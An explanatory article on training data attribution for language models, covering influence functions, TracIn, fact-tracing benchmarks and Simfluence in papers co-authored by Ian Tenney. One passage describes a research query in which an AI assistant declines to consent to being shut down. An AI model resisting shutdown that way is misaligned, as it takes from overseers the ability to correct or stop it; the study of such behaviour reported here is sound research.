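# Ian Tenney's co-authored work on tracing language model behavior to training data

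## What training data attribution is and how examples are scored

Training data attribution (TDA) is a family of methods that trace a machine learning model's output back to the training examples responsible for it. A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to better predict a huge body of text. If a model completes "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of" with "Paris", some of that text presumably taught it to, and TDA researchers want to know which passages did. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) used this query in their slides for the machine learning conference ICLR. The top passage they retrieved from C4, a large corpus of web text, introduces David as a French painter born in Paris in 1748.

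Ian Tenney has co-authored three papers on this problem. As of 2025 he was a staff research scientist on the People + AI Research (PAIR) team at Google DeepMind, where his group works on interpretability, the study of why models behave as they do. His homepage lists the question "Why did a model make this particular prediction?" first, followed by questions about what knowledge a model's parameters store and how people can form their own mental models of AI. He is the fifth of seven authors of Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, which introduced the narrower task of fact tracing, or finding the training examples that taught a language model a particular fact. He is also the fifth of six authors of Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), *Simfluence*, and the last of five on Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024),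 *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Tolga Bolukbasi is on all three papers, Kelvin Guu on the first two, and Lucas Dixon, a former co-lead of PAIR, on the last two.

### Loss, gradients and queries

The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicted it. For language models it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct text, so a probability of 0.05 means a loss of about 3.0 and a probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.1. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased a little. Each training step computes the gradient on some examples and shifts every parameter a small distance in the opposite direction, with the learning rate setting the distance. Training repeats this step many times, and developers usually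 save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, along the way.

The query is the test example or model output that someone wants to trace, here the sentence about David together with its completion. The influence of a training example is how much training on it changes the model's loss or probability on the query. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, called an example that lowers the query's loss a "proponent" and one that raises it an "opponent". Akyürek and colleagues also use "proponent" for an example that their dataset labels as stating the fact in question. An example can be a proponent in this second sense but not the first, because training on a passage barely changes the loss if the model has already learned the fact it states.

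### Leaving one example out

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) defines a training example's influence as how the model's prediction would change if that example were missing from the training set. The direct way to measure this is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training again from the start, and comparing the loss on the query before and after.

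Measuring one example's influence by retraining takes one training run, so scoring every example takes as many runs as there are examples. The English part of C4, on which Chang and colleagues trained their models, has 365 million examples. A single run of pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text, can take months. Repeating it 365 million times is infeasible, so practical methods estimate influence from training that has already happened.

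Pruthi and colleagues point out another problem with the counterfactual, besides the compute it takes. Suppose twenty web pages give David's birthplace. Deleting any one changes almost nothing, so all twenty score near zero, even though the model learned the fact from them. Simfluence was motivated by this kind of problem with additive influence, the assumption that the effect of a set of examples is the sum of their separate effects.

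### Influence functions

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning. An influence function uses calculus to work out how the finished model would change if a training example were given slightly more weight, rather than deleted.

Start with trained parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average training loss. At that point the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Now add a small weight $\epsilon$ to the loss on one training example $z$. Its gradient pulls the parameters away from $\hat\theta$ until the pull of the other examples balances it. How far they move depends on the curvature of the training loss, which the Hessian $H$ records: a matrix of second derivatives with an entry for every pair of parameters. The balance condition is $H\,\Delta\theta = -\epsilon\,\nabla L(z)$, so the parameters move by $-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla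 L(z)$. Multiplying this by the gradient of the query $q$ turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the query's loss, and per unit of weight the result is

$$\mathcal{I}(z,q) = -\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

A negative value means that more weight on $z$ lowers the query's loss, which makes $z$ a proponent. (Guu and colleagues drop the minus sign, so proponents score above zero.) Deleting one of $n$ examples amounts to giving it a weight of $-1/n$, so the predicted change in the query's loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$. The inverse Hessian accounts for the curvature of the training loss, since the same gradient moves the parameters further in directions where that loss is nearly flat.

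Koh and Liang checked the formula against real retraining. For one misclassified image of a handwritten digit, they took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence, removed each in turn, and retrained a logistic regression model every time. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. Logistic regression fits the theory's assumptions because its loss has a single lowest point, but large neural networks break them. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and according to the online explainer *Influence functions*, the Hessian may have no inverse when a network has more parameters than the data can determine.

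The Hessian is also very large, with 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters. Forming and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for a model with $p$ parameters. Koh and Liang avoid building it by approximating the product of its inverse and the query's gradient. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used a more structured approximation to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant declines to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model they shared its theme, and the most influential was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew says goodbye to its computer,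 Hal.

It is hard to say exactly what the scores measure. Grosse and colleagues themselves warn that in neural networks influence functions match real retraining poorly. They treat the scores as estimates of a more local effect, close to the model's final parameters, and expect them to miss larger reorganizations during training. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions did badly in most of the settings they tested. They attributed this partly to the definition itself, since a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behavior. Researchers still use the formula as a standard of comparison. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) proposed scoring sets of examples by how much uncertainty their removal adds at the query, and showed that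 for single examples their score agrees with classical influence.

### TracIn

Pruthi and colleagues replaced the counterfactual with a question of credit. Over one actual training run, the loss on the query goes from a high value to a low one in many small steps, and each step uses known examples. So credit every drop to the example in use when it happened. If $T_z$ is the set of steps that trained on $z$, and $L_t(q)$ is the query's loss after step $t$, then

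$$\text{TracIn-Ideal}(z,q) = \sum_{t \in T_z} \big( L_{t-1}(q) - L_t(q) \big)$$

Suppose the model trains on an example three times. The query's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 the first time, falls from 1.9 to 1.8 the second, and rises from 1.2 to 1.3 the third. The example's score is 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4. The scores of all the training examples sum to exactly the drop in the query's loss over the whole run.

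As its name suggests, the "ideal" score is impractical. It requires choosing the query before training starts and recording its loss at every step. The formula also assumes one example per step, but real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide a drop in loss among the examples in a batch.

TracIn-CP (for "checkpoint") gets round this by estimating the drops afterwards. For a small movement $\Delta\theta$ of the parameters, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line over short distances, gives a change in the query's loss of about $\nabla L(q)\cdot\Delta\theta$. A step of plain gradient descent on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\,\nabla L(z)$. Put the one into the other and the query's loss falls by about $\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(q)$. Summing over the saved checkpoints $C$ gives the score:

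$$\text{TracIn-CP}(z,q) = \sum_{t \in C} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_t)$$

The dot denotes the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. A large positive value means that a step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers the loss on $q$. Guu and colleagues call the quantity a hypothetical loss reduction because the model was probably training on something else at each checkpoint. They also show that the same substitution gives influence functions if one replaces the ordinary gradient step with a single step of Newton's method, $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, from the final checkpoint.

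Pruthi and colleagues tested the straight-line approximation on a small digit-recognition network of 240,000 parameters and found a correlation of 0.978 between estimated and actual changes in loss at each step. They also planted wrong labels in a tenth of an image dataset and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for the rival methods, including influence functions. These results are good, but they come from small image classifiers, and finding wrong labels is easier than finding the source of a fact. Language models are also rarely trained with plain gradient descent. Optimizers such as Adam and Adafactor rescale every entry of the gradient, which is why Guu and colleagues often saw TracIn-CP predict loss curves with a reasonable shape but the wrong scale.

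### Normalizing the gradients

Raw dot products can also rank a training example highly because its gradient is large, even when another example's gradient is better aligned with the query's. Suppose a model has two parameters and the query's gradient is (1, 2). Training example A has gradient (2, 4), which points in the same direction as the query's. Example B has gradient (30, 0), which is zero for the second parameter, where the query's gradient is largest. The dot product with the query is 2 + 8 = 10 for A and 30 for B, so B ranks above A.

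The usual remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, which turns the dot product into a cosine, a measure of direction only. The cosine is 1 for A and 30 / (√5 × 30) ≈ 0.447 for B, and the ranking flips. A different query, with gradient (3, −1), shows what else changes:

| Training example | Dot product, query (1, 2) | Cosine, query (1, 2) | Dot product, query (3, −1) | Cosine, query (3, −1) |
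|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 4) | 10 | 1.000 | 2 | 0.141 |
| B = (30, 0) | 30 | 0.447 | 90 | 0.949 |

B ranks first for both queries with dot products, but only for the query it resembles with cosines. Real corpora contain many outliers like B, whose very large gradients make them top proponents for many unrelated queries. Akyürek and colleagues therefore use "TracIn" to mean the normalized version.

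With normalization, the cosine no longer estimates how much a training step on an example would lower the query's loss. By the Taylor argument, at a learning rate of 0.01, a step on B would lower the loss on the first query by 0.3, compared with 0.1 for a step on A. Chang and colleagues, who keep the normalization in their method, TrackStar, say it instead identifies the examples that change the query's loss most for a given amount of change in the model's overall loss. That is arguably more useful for finding the source of a particular fact.

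### Scoring without gradients

A cheaper approach compares what happens inside the model when it processes two texts. Each layer of a language model turns the text into lists of numbers, its hidden representations. Akyürek and colleagues average these over the positions in the output to get one vector $h$ per example, and score a training example by the cosine between its vector and the query's:

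$$\text{sim}(z,q) = \frac{h(z)\cdot h(q)}{\lVert h(z)\rVert\,\lVert h(q)\rVert}$$

This method uses neither the loss nor the course of training. A high score means that the model represents two texts similarly, and concluding that the model learned one from the other requires a further assumption. Akyürek and colleagues concede that the method has less theoretical support than gradient-based methods, but include it because earlier work had found that it sometimes performs better.

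BM25 leaves out the model altogether. It is a standard text search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. In its common form, the score of a passage $d$ is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{w \in q} \text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,d)\,(k+1)}{f(w,d) + k\,\big(1 - b + b\,|d|/\ell\big)}$$

where $f(w,d)$ counts how often the word $w$ occurs in the passage, $|d|$ is the passage's length and $\ell$ the average length. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is larger the fewer passages contain the word, so a match on "Jacques-Louis" counts for far more than a match on "was". The constant $k$ limits how much a repeated word can add, and $b$ sets the penalty for long passages. For fact tracing, the query's words include the answer as well as the prompt.

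BM25 ignores word order and meaning. A passage saying that the painter of *The Death of Marat* came from the French capital would score close to zero on the query about David. Akyürek and colleagues used BM25 as a baseline, and it beat the neural methods on their real-world facts. It did so even though it would give identical rankings for two quite different models trained on the same corpus, which looks like a disqualifying flaw in a method for explaining one model's behavior.

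### Grading a ranking

These methods all produce a ranked list of training examples for each query. Researchers compare the lists using two measures from the study of search engines.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on the first correct result for each query. It is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by that result's rank. If the first correct results for three queries are at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3 ≈ 0.567. The measure is most sensitive to changes near the top of the ranking. If the first correct result drops from first place to second, the query's score falls by 0.5, as much as if it dropped from second place to not appearing at all.

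The papers measure recall at 10 differently. It usually means the share of all the correct examples for a query that appear in the top ten results. If a query has four correct examples and three are in the top ten, recall is 0.75. If it has a hundred, recall cannot exceed 0.10. Akyürek and colleagues must be using this definition, because on their synthetic facts TracIn has a recall of only 8% although 99.5% of its top ten results are correct. Chang and colleagues instead count the share of queries with at least one correct example in the top ten, which would be 1.0 for the three queries above. Recall figures from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

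Both measures also need a list of the training examples that count as correct for each query. No such list existed for a model pretrained on a large part of the web, so Akyürek and colleagues had to find a way to make one.

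## Tracing facts to their sources: the 2022 benchmark

Akyürek and colleagues got their list of correct examples by teaching a model new facts, a procedure they call novel fact injection. They found facts that a pretrained model got wrong, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller dataset) on sentences stating those facts until it got them right. The model must have learned the facts from the added sentences, so a good tracing method should rank those sentences above all other training examples.

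It is unclear when a model counts as knowing a fact, for example if it states the fact with 10% probability. A model can also learn a fact indirectly, such as by inferring that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu. The benchmark counts only literal statements of a fact as sources, so a method that found the Honolulu sentence would get no credit. To address both problems, Akyürek and colleagues built a second dataset, made up of invented facts that no model could already know or infer.

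### The two datasets

FTRACE-TREx, the dataset of real facts, takes its training examples from TREx, a collection of encyclopedia abstracts with labels for the facts each sentence expresses. A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Kenneth Leighton", "plays" and "piano". For each fact in a sentence, Akyürek and colleagues blank out either the subject or the object, and the model learns to fill the gap. This gives 1,560,453 masked examples. The 31,479 queries come from LAMA, a test set that phrases the same facts with simple templates ("Kenneth Leighton plays ..."). A query has 83 proponents on average, counting different blanks in the same sentence separately. Each sentence gets the highest score of any of its masked versions, because the goal is to find the right sentence.

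The TREx labels are partly automatic and contain errors. For the query about Leighton, a sentence saying that he wrote a fantasia for piano counts as correct, although it does not say that he plays the piano. BM25's top three results are all versions of this sentence, and all count as correct. TracIn's top three, which are about a school called Leighton Park, a priest called Kenneth Bray and a church on Leighton Road, are clearly wrong, but labels like this favor methods that match words.

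FTRACE-Synth has 5,000 invented entities with numbers for names. Each has four spellings, so the fourth entity appears as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" and "entity-IV". The 37 relations come from TREx, and each has a paraphrase. The dataset contains 50,000 facts, 3.19 million masked examples that each state two facts, and 10,000 queries with 62 proponents each. The spellings and paraphrases make word matching harder. For example, one query states that entity-3300 was written in entity-CMXCVII, and one of its proponents, which shares no words with it, states the same fact by giving CMXCVII-entity as the writing place of entity-MMMCCC.

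The model is mT5-base, a multilingual model with 580 million parameters that was pretrained to fill in blanks in text. Its top three guesses included the right answer for 24.3% of the TREx queries before fine-tuning and 47.42% afterwards. On the synthetic queries, its accuracy rose from 0 to 81%. The main tests use only facts learned in fine-tuning, meaning that the right answer was missing from the top three guesses before and ranked first afterwards. Akyürek and colleagues averaged results over three random samples of 200 such queries for TREx and two for the synthetic data. The model's pretraining data included all of Wikipedia, so the TREx facts were not entirely new to it, and it may have already partly learned some of them.

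### The candidate set

Scoring 1.56 million examples with TracIn for every query would have cost too much. Compressing the gradients would have made it cheaper, but then a bad result could have been the fault of the compression. Akyürek and colleagues instead scored a few hundred candidates per query:

- all of the query's true proponents
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranks highest
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
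- 100 random examples of any kind

The same-answer examples are there because neural methods tend to retrieve them by mistake.

This set contains every right answer but only some of the wrong ones. Suppose TracIn ranks the first proponent third among the candidates. In the full dataset, the two wrong examples above it would still be above it, and some of the million-plus examples that nobody scored might be too. So its real rank is third or worse, and TracIn's score on the candidates is an upper bound. BM25's score is exact, because its top 100 results are all in the set. (If its first proponent comes below the top 100, the rank could be off, but such a query adds less than 0.01 to its reciprocal rank.)

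A method that loses to BM25 on the candidates would also lose on the full dataset, but one that wins on the candidates might still lose on the full dataset.

### Real facts: BM25 wins

The table gives the FTRACE-TREx results on a scale from 0 to 100. The neural methods can use checkpoints from either pretraining or fine-tuning, while BM25 uses no model. "Representation similarity" is the cosine between hidden representations.

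| Method | MRR, pretraining checkpoints | MRR, fine-tuning checkpoints | Recall at 10, pretraining | Recall at 10, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.55 | 77.55 | 60.89 | 60.89 |
| TracIn | 62.38 | 48.56 | 57.54 | 56.02 |
| Representation similarity | 60.59 | 64.29 | 54.91 | 57.89 |
| TracIn + representation similarity | 67.66 | 58.52 | 61.59 | 61.72 |
| All examples with the query's answer | 14.50 | 14.50 | 10.32 | 10.32 |

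BM25's MRR is about ten points higher than the best neural result, which comes from adding the scores of the two neural methods. BM25 ran with default settings, while Akyürek and colleagues picked the best layers and options for the neural methods. By the candidate-set argument, BM25 would also score higher on the full dataset. The neural methods do far better than the last row of the table, so they are doing more than matching answers.

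The combined neural method has slightly higher recall than BM25, at 61.72 against 60.89. The difference is well within the error of 2.31 on BM25's figure, and the neural figure is an upper bound, so the combined method at best ties with BM25.

Akyürek and colleagues tested only one model and warned that others might behave differently. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) reran a smaller version of the test, with 285 queries and 6,708 training examples, on three newer models. BM25 scored highest on all three. On the largest, Llama-3.1-8B, its MRR was 0.850, compared with 0.500 for representation similarity and 0.465 for the cosine between gradients.

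### What helped TracIn

Akyürek and colleagues also changed one setting of TracIn at a time and re-optimized the rest. These are the effects on MRR:

| Change | Pretraining checkpoints | Fine-tuning checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Stop normalizing gradients | −32.90 | −3.36 |
| Stop rescaling by Adafactor's statistics | −7.20 | −3.83 |
| Use the best single checkpoint instead of three | +0.60 | +0.51 |
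| Include the end-of-sentence token | −24.77 | +5.50 |

Normalization matters most, at least with the pretraining checkpoints. Rescaling gradients by Adafactor's statistics of past gradients helps because mT5 was trained with Adafactor, so its updates differed from the raw gradients. With the fine-tuning checkpoints, the changes in the first three rows are smaller than their error bars.

The end-of-sentence token hurts the pretrained model because that model learned to fill several blanks in a row, so it assigns a low probability to the output ending after one. Including the token helps with the fine-tuning checkpoints, where TracIn could reach about 54 instead of the 48.56 in the main results.

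The recall column in the same table seems to contain a mistake. Seven of its eight entries equal the new MRR minus the old recall, so they don't measure recall.

TracIn and representation similarity both worked best with the embedding layer, the first layer, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. TracIn used only that layer's gradient, and representation similarity used its output. Akyürek and colleagues take this as a sign that representation similarity works largely by matching words, but argue that TracIn also uses context, because its gradient passes back through the whole network. The gradient does reflect context, but it is nonzero only for tokens that occur in the text. The dot product of two texts' gradients therefore depends only on tokens they share, which may be why TracIn retrieved so many unrelated Leightons.

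### Invented facts: TracIn wins

On FTRACE-Synth the order flips. Precision at 10 is the share of the top ten results that are correct.

| Method | MRR | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 100.00 | 99.50 |
| Representation similarity | 99.58 | 97.12 |
| BM25 | 87.69 | 52.02 |
| All examples with the query's answer | 36.47 | 30.43 |

TracIn's first result is always correct, and almost half of BM25's top ten are wrong. But TracIn picked out about 62 proponents from only a few hundred candidates, while the full dataset has 3.19 million examples, so Akyürek and colleagues call the neural figures upper bounds. The result does show that TracIn can recognize a fact stated in different words, at least when the queries and the training sentences come from the same small set of templates.

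### Saturation

Akyürek and colleagues blame much of TracIn's trouble with real facts on saturation. If the model already knows a fact when fine-tuning starts, its loss on the query is near zero and so is the gradient, which leaves little for TracIn to work with. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give the size of this effect. For a token that the model predicts with probability $p$,

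$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

The left side is the gradient of the usual loss. The right side uses the negative log-odds, whose gradient does not vanish as the model becomes confident. The factor $1-p$ is 0.95 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.05, but only 0.01 when that probability is 0.99.

For a single token, the model's confidence in its prediction only shrinks the gradient, and normalizing would undo that. In longer text, the tokens it predicts confidently also contribute little to the gradient compared with the tokens it is unsure about, even if the confident ones state the fact.

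If saturation were the main problem, fine-tuning checkpoints should work best for facts learned in fine-tuning, because that is when the loss on them fell. For facts learned in pretraining, pretraining checkpoints should work best. TracIn's MRR goes the other way in both cases:

| Facts learned in | Pretraining checkpoints | Fine-tuning checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 62.38 | 48.56 |
| Pretraining | 54.45 | 64.18 |

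The first row is especially awkward because the pretraining checkpoints trace the facts better than checkpoints from the training that taught the model those facts. The pretraining checkpoints were saved before the model trained on any of the masked examples, so their scores describe training steps that never happened.

The fine-tuning checkpoints may have come too late. The first is from step 5,000, when the model may already have learned many of the facts, whereas in pretraining it had not yet learned any of them. This could reconcile the first row with the saturation account, but not the second, where TracIn did best with checkpoints from after the model had learned the facts. Akyürek and colleagues caution that the facts learned in pretraining have 2.5 times as many proponents. This makes the two rows hard to compare, but each row compares checkpoints on the same kind of fact.

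Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, found something similar with GPT-2. They measured how well attribution scores predict the behavior of models retrained on random subsets of the data. Scores from GPT-2 before it had trained on the dataset had a correlation of 0.1821, slightly better than the 0.1613 from the fine-tuned model. They suggest that gradients from an untrained model still point in directions that reduce the loss. The difference is small, but it is more evidence that the checkpoint being explained does not always give the best attribution scores.

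The synthetic results do not settle the matter either, because the synthetic test is easier. The invented facts rule out saturation from pretraining, and TracIn's score rises to 100. But representation similarity, which uses no gradients and so is unaffected by vanishing ones, also rises, from 64.29 to 99.58. Even BM25 improves by ten points, on data designed to hinder it.

A more direct test is to correct for saturation and see how much of the gap closes. Yu and colleagues did this on FTRACE-TREx by swapping the usual loss for the negative log-odds. They used a smaller mT5 and ranked the full dataset instead of a candidate set. For 50 facts with 11,522 labeled proponents between them, each method selected 11,522 examples. EK-FAC, the approximation to influence functions that Grosse and colleagues used, found 17% of each fact's proponents on average with the usual loss and 27% with the new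 one. Plain gradient dot products went from 8% to 17%, and BM25 found 76%. So saturation does hurt gradient methods, but it explains only a small part of BM25's lead. (Whether the labeled sentences are really the ones the model relies on is a separate matter, which the 2024 paper took up.)

### The first version

The first version of *Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Xiong and colleagues, May 2022) already made the saturation claim, on weaker evidence. It reported that TracIn with fine-tuning checkpoints did "much better" on facts learned in fine-tuning than on facts learned in pretraining, but the figures were 29.49 and 29.16, a difference well within the error.

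The first version had no synthetic data, and its main results were for facts learned in pretraining, with TracIn at 53.21 and BM25 at 77.75. Its abstract concluded of gradients and hidden representations that "neither can fact-trace reliably". The published version, from December 2022, says more mildly that "much headroom remains", and that TDA methods might have advantages over text search once the confounding factors are removed. The conclusion softened because of the new synthetic results. The results on real facts hardly support the change, since BM25 also stayed ahead on the new main test.

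In the first version, the authors also looked through the errors and found that a typical wrong result expressed the right relation but about the wrong subject and object. The errors were mostly not sentences from which the model could have inferred the fact indirectly. Such sentences could have made a method look bad, because the labels give no credit for them.

### Later benchmarks

Researchers still use FTRACE-TREx, often with a different pool of candidates. *TRAK* (2023), for example, used all the proponents plus 300 distractors per query. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) used a shared pool of 10,000 examples for 100 random queries and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. BM25 scored 0.40, while TracIn scored 0.02, with a recall of about 1%. TracIn's candidate-set scores were always upper bounds, and there are two reasons to expect a lower score here: *FASTTRACK*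 used a larger pool and did not restrict its queries to newly learned facts.

FASTTRACK reached 0.72. It sorts the training data into clusters with keywords, finds the clusters that match the query, and then uses a language model to judge whether each example supports the fact. This works well for finding passages that state a fact, but the judge doesn't use the internals of the model under study, so like BM25 it cannot identify which of those passages the model learned from.

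Jiao and colleagues argue that FTRACE-TREx favors BM25 because its queries and sources share so many words. In DATE-LM they fine-tuned models on false facts instead. They chose 20 entities and replaced each with the same other entity in half of its training examples, such as Italy with Canada. A model trained this way learns that a certain Italian cheese comes from Canada, and may then also generate the claim that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The task is to trace that claim to training examples like the one about the cheese. This differs somewhat from fact tracing in the 2022 sense, because the training examples contain the same swap as the query but need not state the same fact.

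The cosine between gradients beat BM25 on all three models. On Llama-3.1-8B it had an MRR of 0.970 and a recall at 50 of 0.626, compared with 0.826 and 0.313 for BM25. But representation similarity practically tied with it on that model (0.965 and 0.625), and the raw dot product of gradients did worse than BM25 on both measures. Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that attribution methods consistently beat the simpler baselines is therefore too strong.

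FTRACE-TREx and DATE-LM differ in their data, queries and task, so it is hard to tell why BM25 wins on only one of them. Yu and colleagues built the CATT benchmark to vary one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on two kinds of invented knowledge: functions that always return the same value, and rules for sending objects to queues. Queries use a format that never appears in the documents about the queried fact. In one variant, the training data also contains distractors, which are short, irrelevant texts in the query's format.

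Yu and colleagues then made two changes to the gradient methods. They used the negative log-odds as the loss, and they scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. The evidence for a fact is usually in a few tokens, so averaging over the whole document dilutes it. For TracIn, only the loss changed. The table shows the share of a fact's $N$ source documents that appear in the top $N$ results, before and after the changes. TrackStar is the method from Tenney's 2024 paper.

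| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| TracIn, normalized | 0.28 → 1.00 | 0.15 → 0.72 | 0.05 → 0.35 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |

Before the changes, TracIn scores far below its near-perfect results on FTRACE-Synth, although these facts are also invented and the largest of these datasets has only 5,000 documents. TracIn's success in 2022 was therefore probably due in large part to short sentences and shared templates. The changes help a lot on the functions, but the rules remain hard for every gradient method. BM25 does well throughout because the names of functions and the attributes in the rules appear in both the query and its sources. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for datasets where word overlap is not a reliable shortcut.

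## Simulating training runs: Simfluence

TracIn and influence functions give each training example one score per query, and researchers usually estimate the effect of a group of examples by adding their scores. Guu and colleagues argue that in real training, the effects of examples often don't add up this way.

One problem is redundancy, such as when twenty web pages all give David's birthplace. Influence functions split the credit evenly among these pages, so each can rank below a page that teaches something trivial but unique. TracIn-Ideal gives most of the credit to whichever page came first in training, because little loss remains for the others to reduce. Some facts also take several examples to learn. A model could learn that Paris is in Europe from one example stating that Paris is in France and another stating that France is in Europe, even if neither example alone affects that query.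 Adding the two examples' individual scores would miss this joint effect, because both scores would be zero.

Simfluence replaces the score with a simulator of training runs. The user supplies a curriculum $c = (c_1, \dots, c_T)$, where $c_t$ is the batch of examples for step $t$, and the query's loss before training, $L_0$. The simulator predicts the query's loss at every step. To estimate how a group of examples affects that loss, the user can simulate training with and without the group, move it to the end, or repeat it ten times. The user can check a prediction against a real run with the same curriculum, so testing a simulator doesn't require labels like those in the 2022 benchmark.

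### A linear simulator

Simfluence-Linear predicts the query's loss after each step from its loss before the step:

$$L_t = \alpha(c_t)\,L_{t-1} + \beta(c_t), \qquad \alpha(c_t) = \sum_{i \in c_t} A_i, \qquad \beta(c_t) = \sum_{i \in c_t} B_i$$

Each training example $i$ has two parameters for the query, a multiplicative influence $A_i$ that scales the current loss and an additive influence $B_i$ that shifts it by a fixed amount. Guu and colleagues also tested an additive version, with $\alpha$ fixed at 1, and a multiplicative one, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.

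They learn the parameters from past runs in which they recorded the query's loss. The method is ridge regression, which minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large parameters:

$$\sum_{t} \big(L_t - \alpha(c_t)L_{t-1} - \beta(c_t)\big)^2 + \lambda\big(\lVert A\rVert^2 + \lVert B\rVert^2\big)$$

With one example per batch, this reduces to fitting a separate line for each training example that predicts the loss after a step from the loss before it. Suppose the past runs trained on an example twice, and the query's loss fell from 4 to 3 the first time and from 2 to 1.6 the second. Without the penalty, the line through these points has slope $A = (3 - 1.6)/(4 - 2) = 0.7$ and intercept $B = 3 - 0.7 \times 4 = 0.2$. If the loss is now 1, the linear simulator predicts that another step on the example will lower it to 0.9. The additive simulator subtracts the average drop of 0.7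 and predicts 0.3. After one more step it predicts −0.4, which is impossible for a negative log-probability.

The linear predictions level off at $B/(1-A) \approx 0.67$. When the loss is below that value, the same example raises it, for instance from 0.5 to 0.55. An example can therefore be a proponent early in training and an opponent later, which a single score cannot represent.

The multiplicative terms also model redundancy. If two examples each halve the loss and it starts at 100, whichever comes first removes 50 and the other removes 25, so the final loss is 25 in either order. Purely additive examples also give the same final loss in any order, so order affects the final loss only when both kinds of term are present. Suppose one example halves the loss and another subtracts 1. From a loss of 4, halving first gives 2 and then 1, while subtracting first gives 3 and then 1.5.

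Simfluence-Linear still cannot represent facts that take a combination of examples to learn, as its authors acknowledge. It carries only the query's current loss from one step to the next. If "Paris is in France" leaves the loss on "Paris is in Europe" unchanged, the simulator has no record of that example when it reaches the second one needed to learn the fact.

### Earlier methods as additive simulators

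TracIn and influence functions turn out to be special cases of the additive simulator. With one example per batch and no penalty, fitting $B_i$ means minimizing $\sum_{t \in T_i} (L_t - L_{t-1} - B_i)^2$ over the steps $T_i$ that trained on example $i$. The best value is the average change in loss:

$$B_i = -\frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{t \in T_i}\big(L_{t-1} - L_t\big)$$

The sum is the TracIn-Ideal score, so an example with a score of 0.4 over three steps has a $B_i$ of −0.4/3 ≈ −0.13. If training uses every example equally often, TracIn-Ideal and $B_i$ rank examples identically.

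To get TracIn-CP, replace the observed losses with the hypothetical ones that the straight-line approximation predicts for a step on example $i$, and average over the saved checkpoints $C$ instead of the steps that really used the example:

$$B_i = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C}\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_t)$$

A single Newton step from the final checkpoint instead gives $B_i = -\nabla L(z_i)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(q)$, which is Koh and Liang's score with its original sign.

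All three methods leave $\alpha$ at 1, so they assume an example has the same effect whatever the current loss. (The tail-patch score in Tenney's 2024 paper is additive too, in that each retrieved example is measured with a separate training step.) The derivation covers only the raw scores, not the normalized TracIn that worked best in the 2022 benchmark.

### Results on held-out runs

Guu and colleagues simulated the fine-tuning of the language models T0 3B, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions on many tasks, and T5-LMA, which lacked that training. The three fine-tuning tasks were picking the more plausible continuation of a sentence (COPA), judging whether one text follows from another (RTE), and working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande). They tuned either the whole model or, for T0 only, a small set of parameters with a method called IA3.

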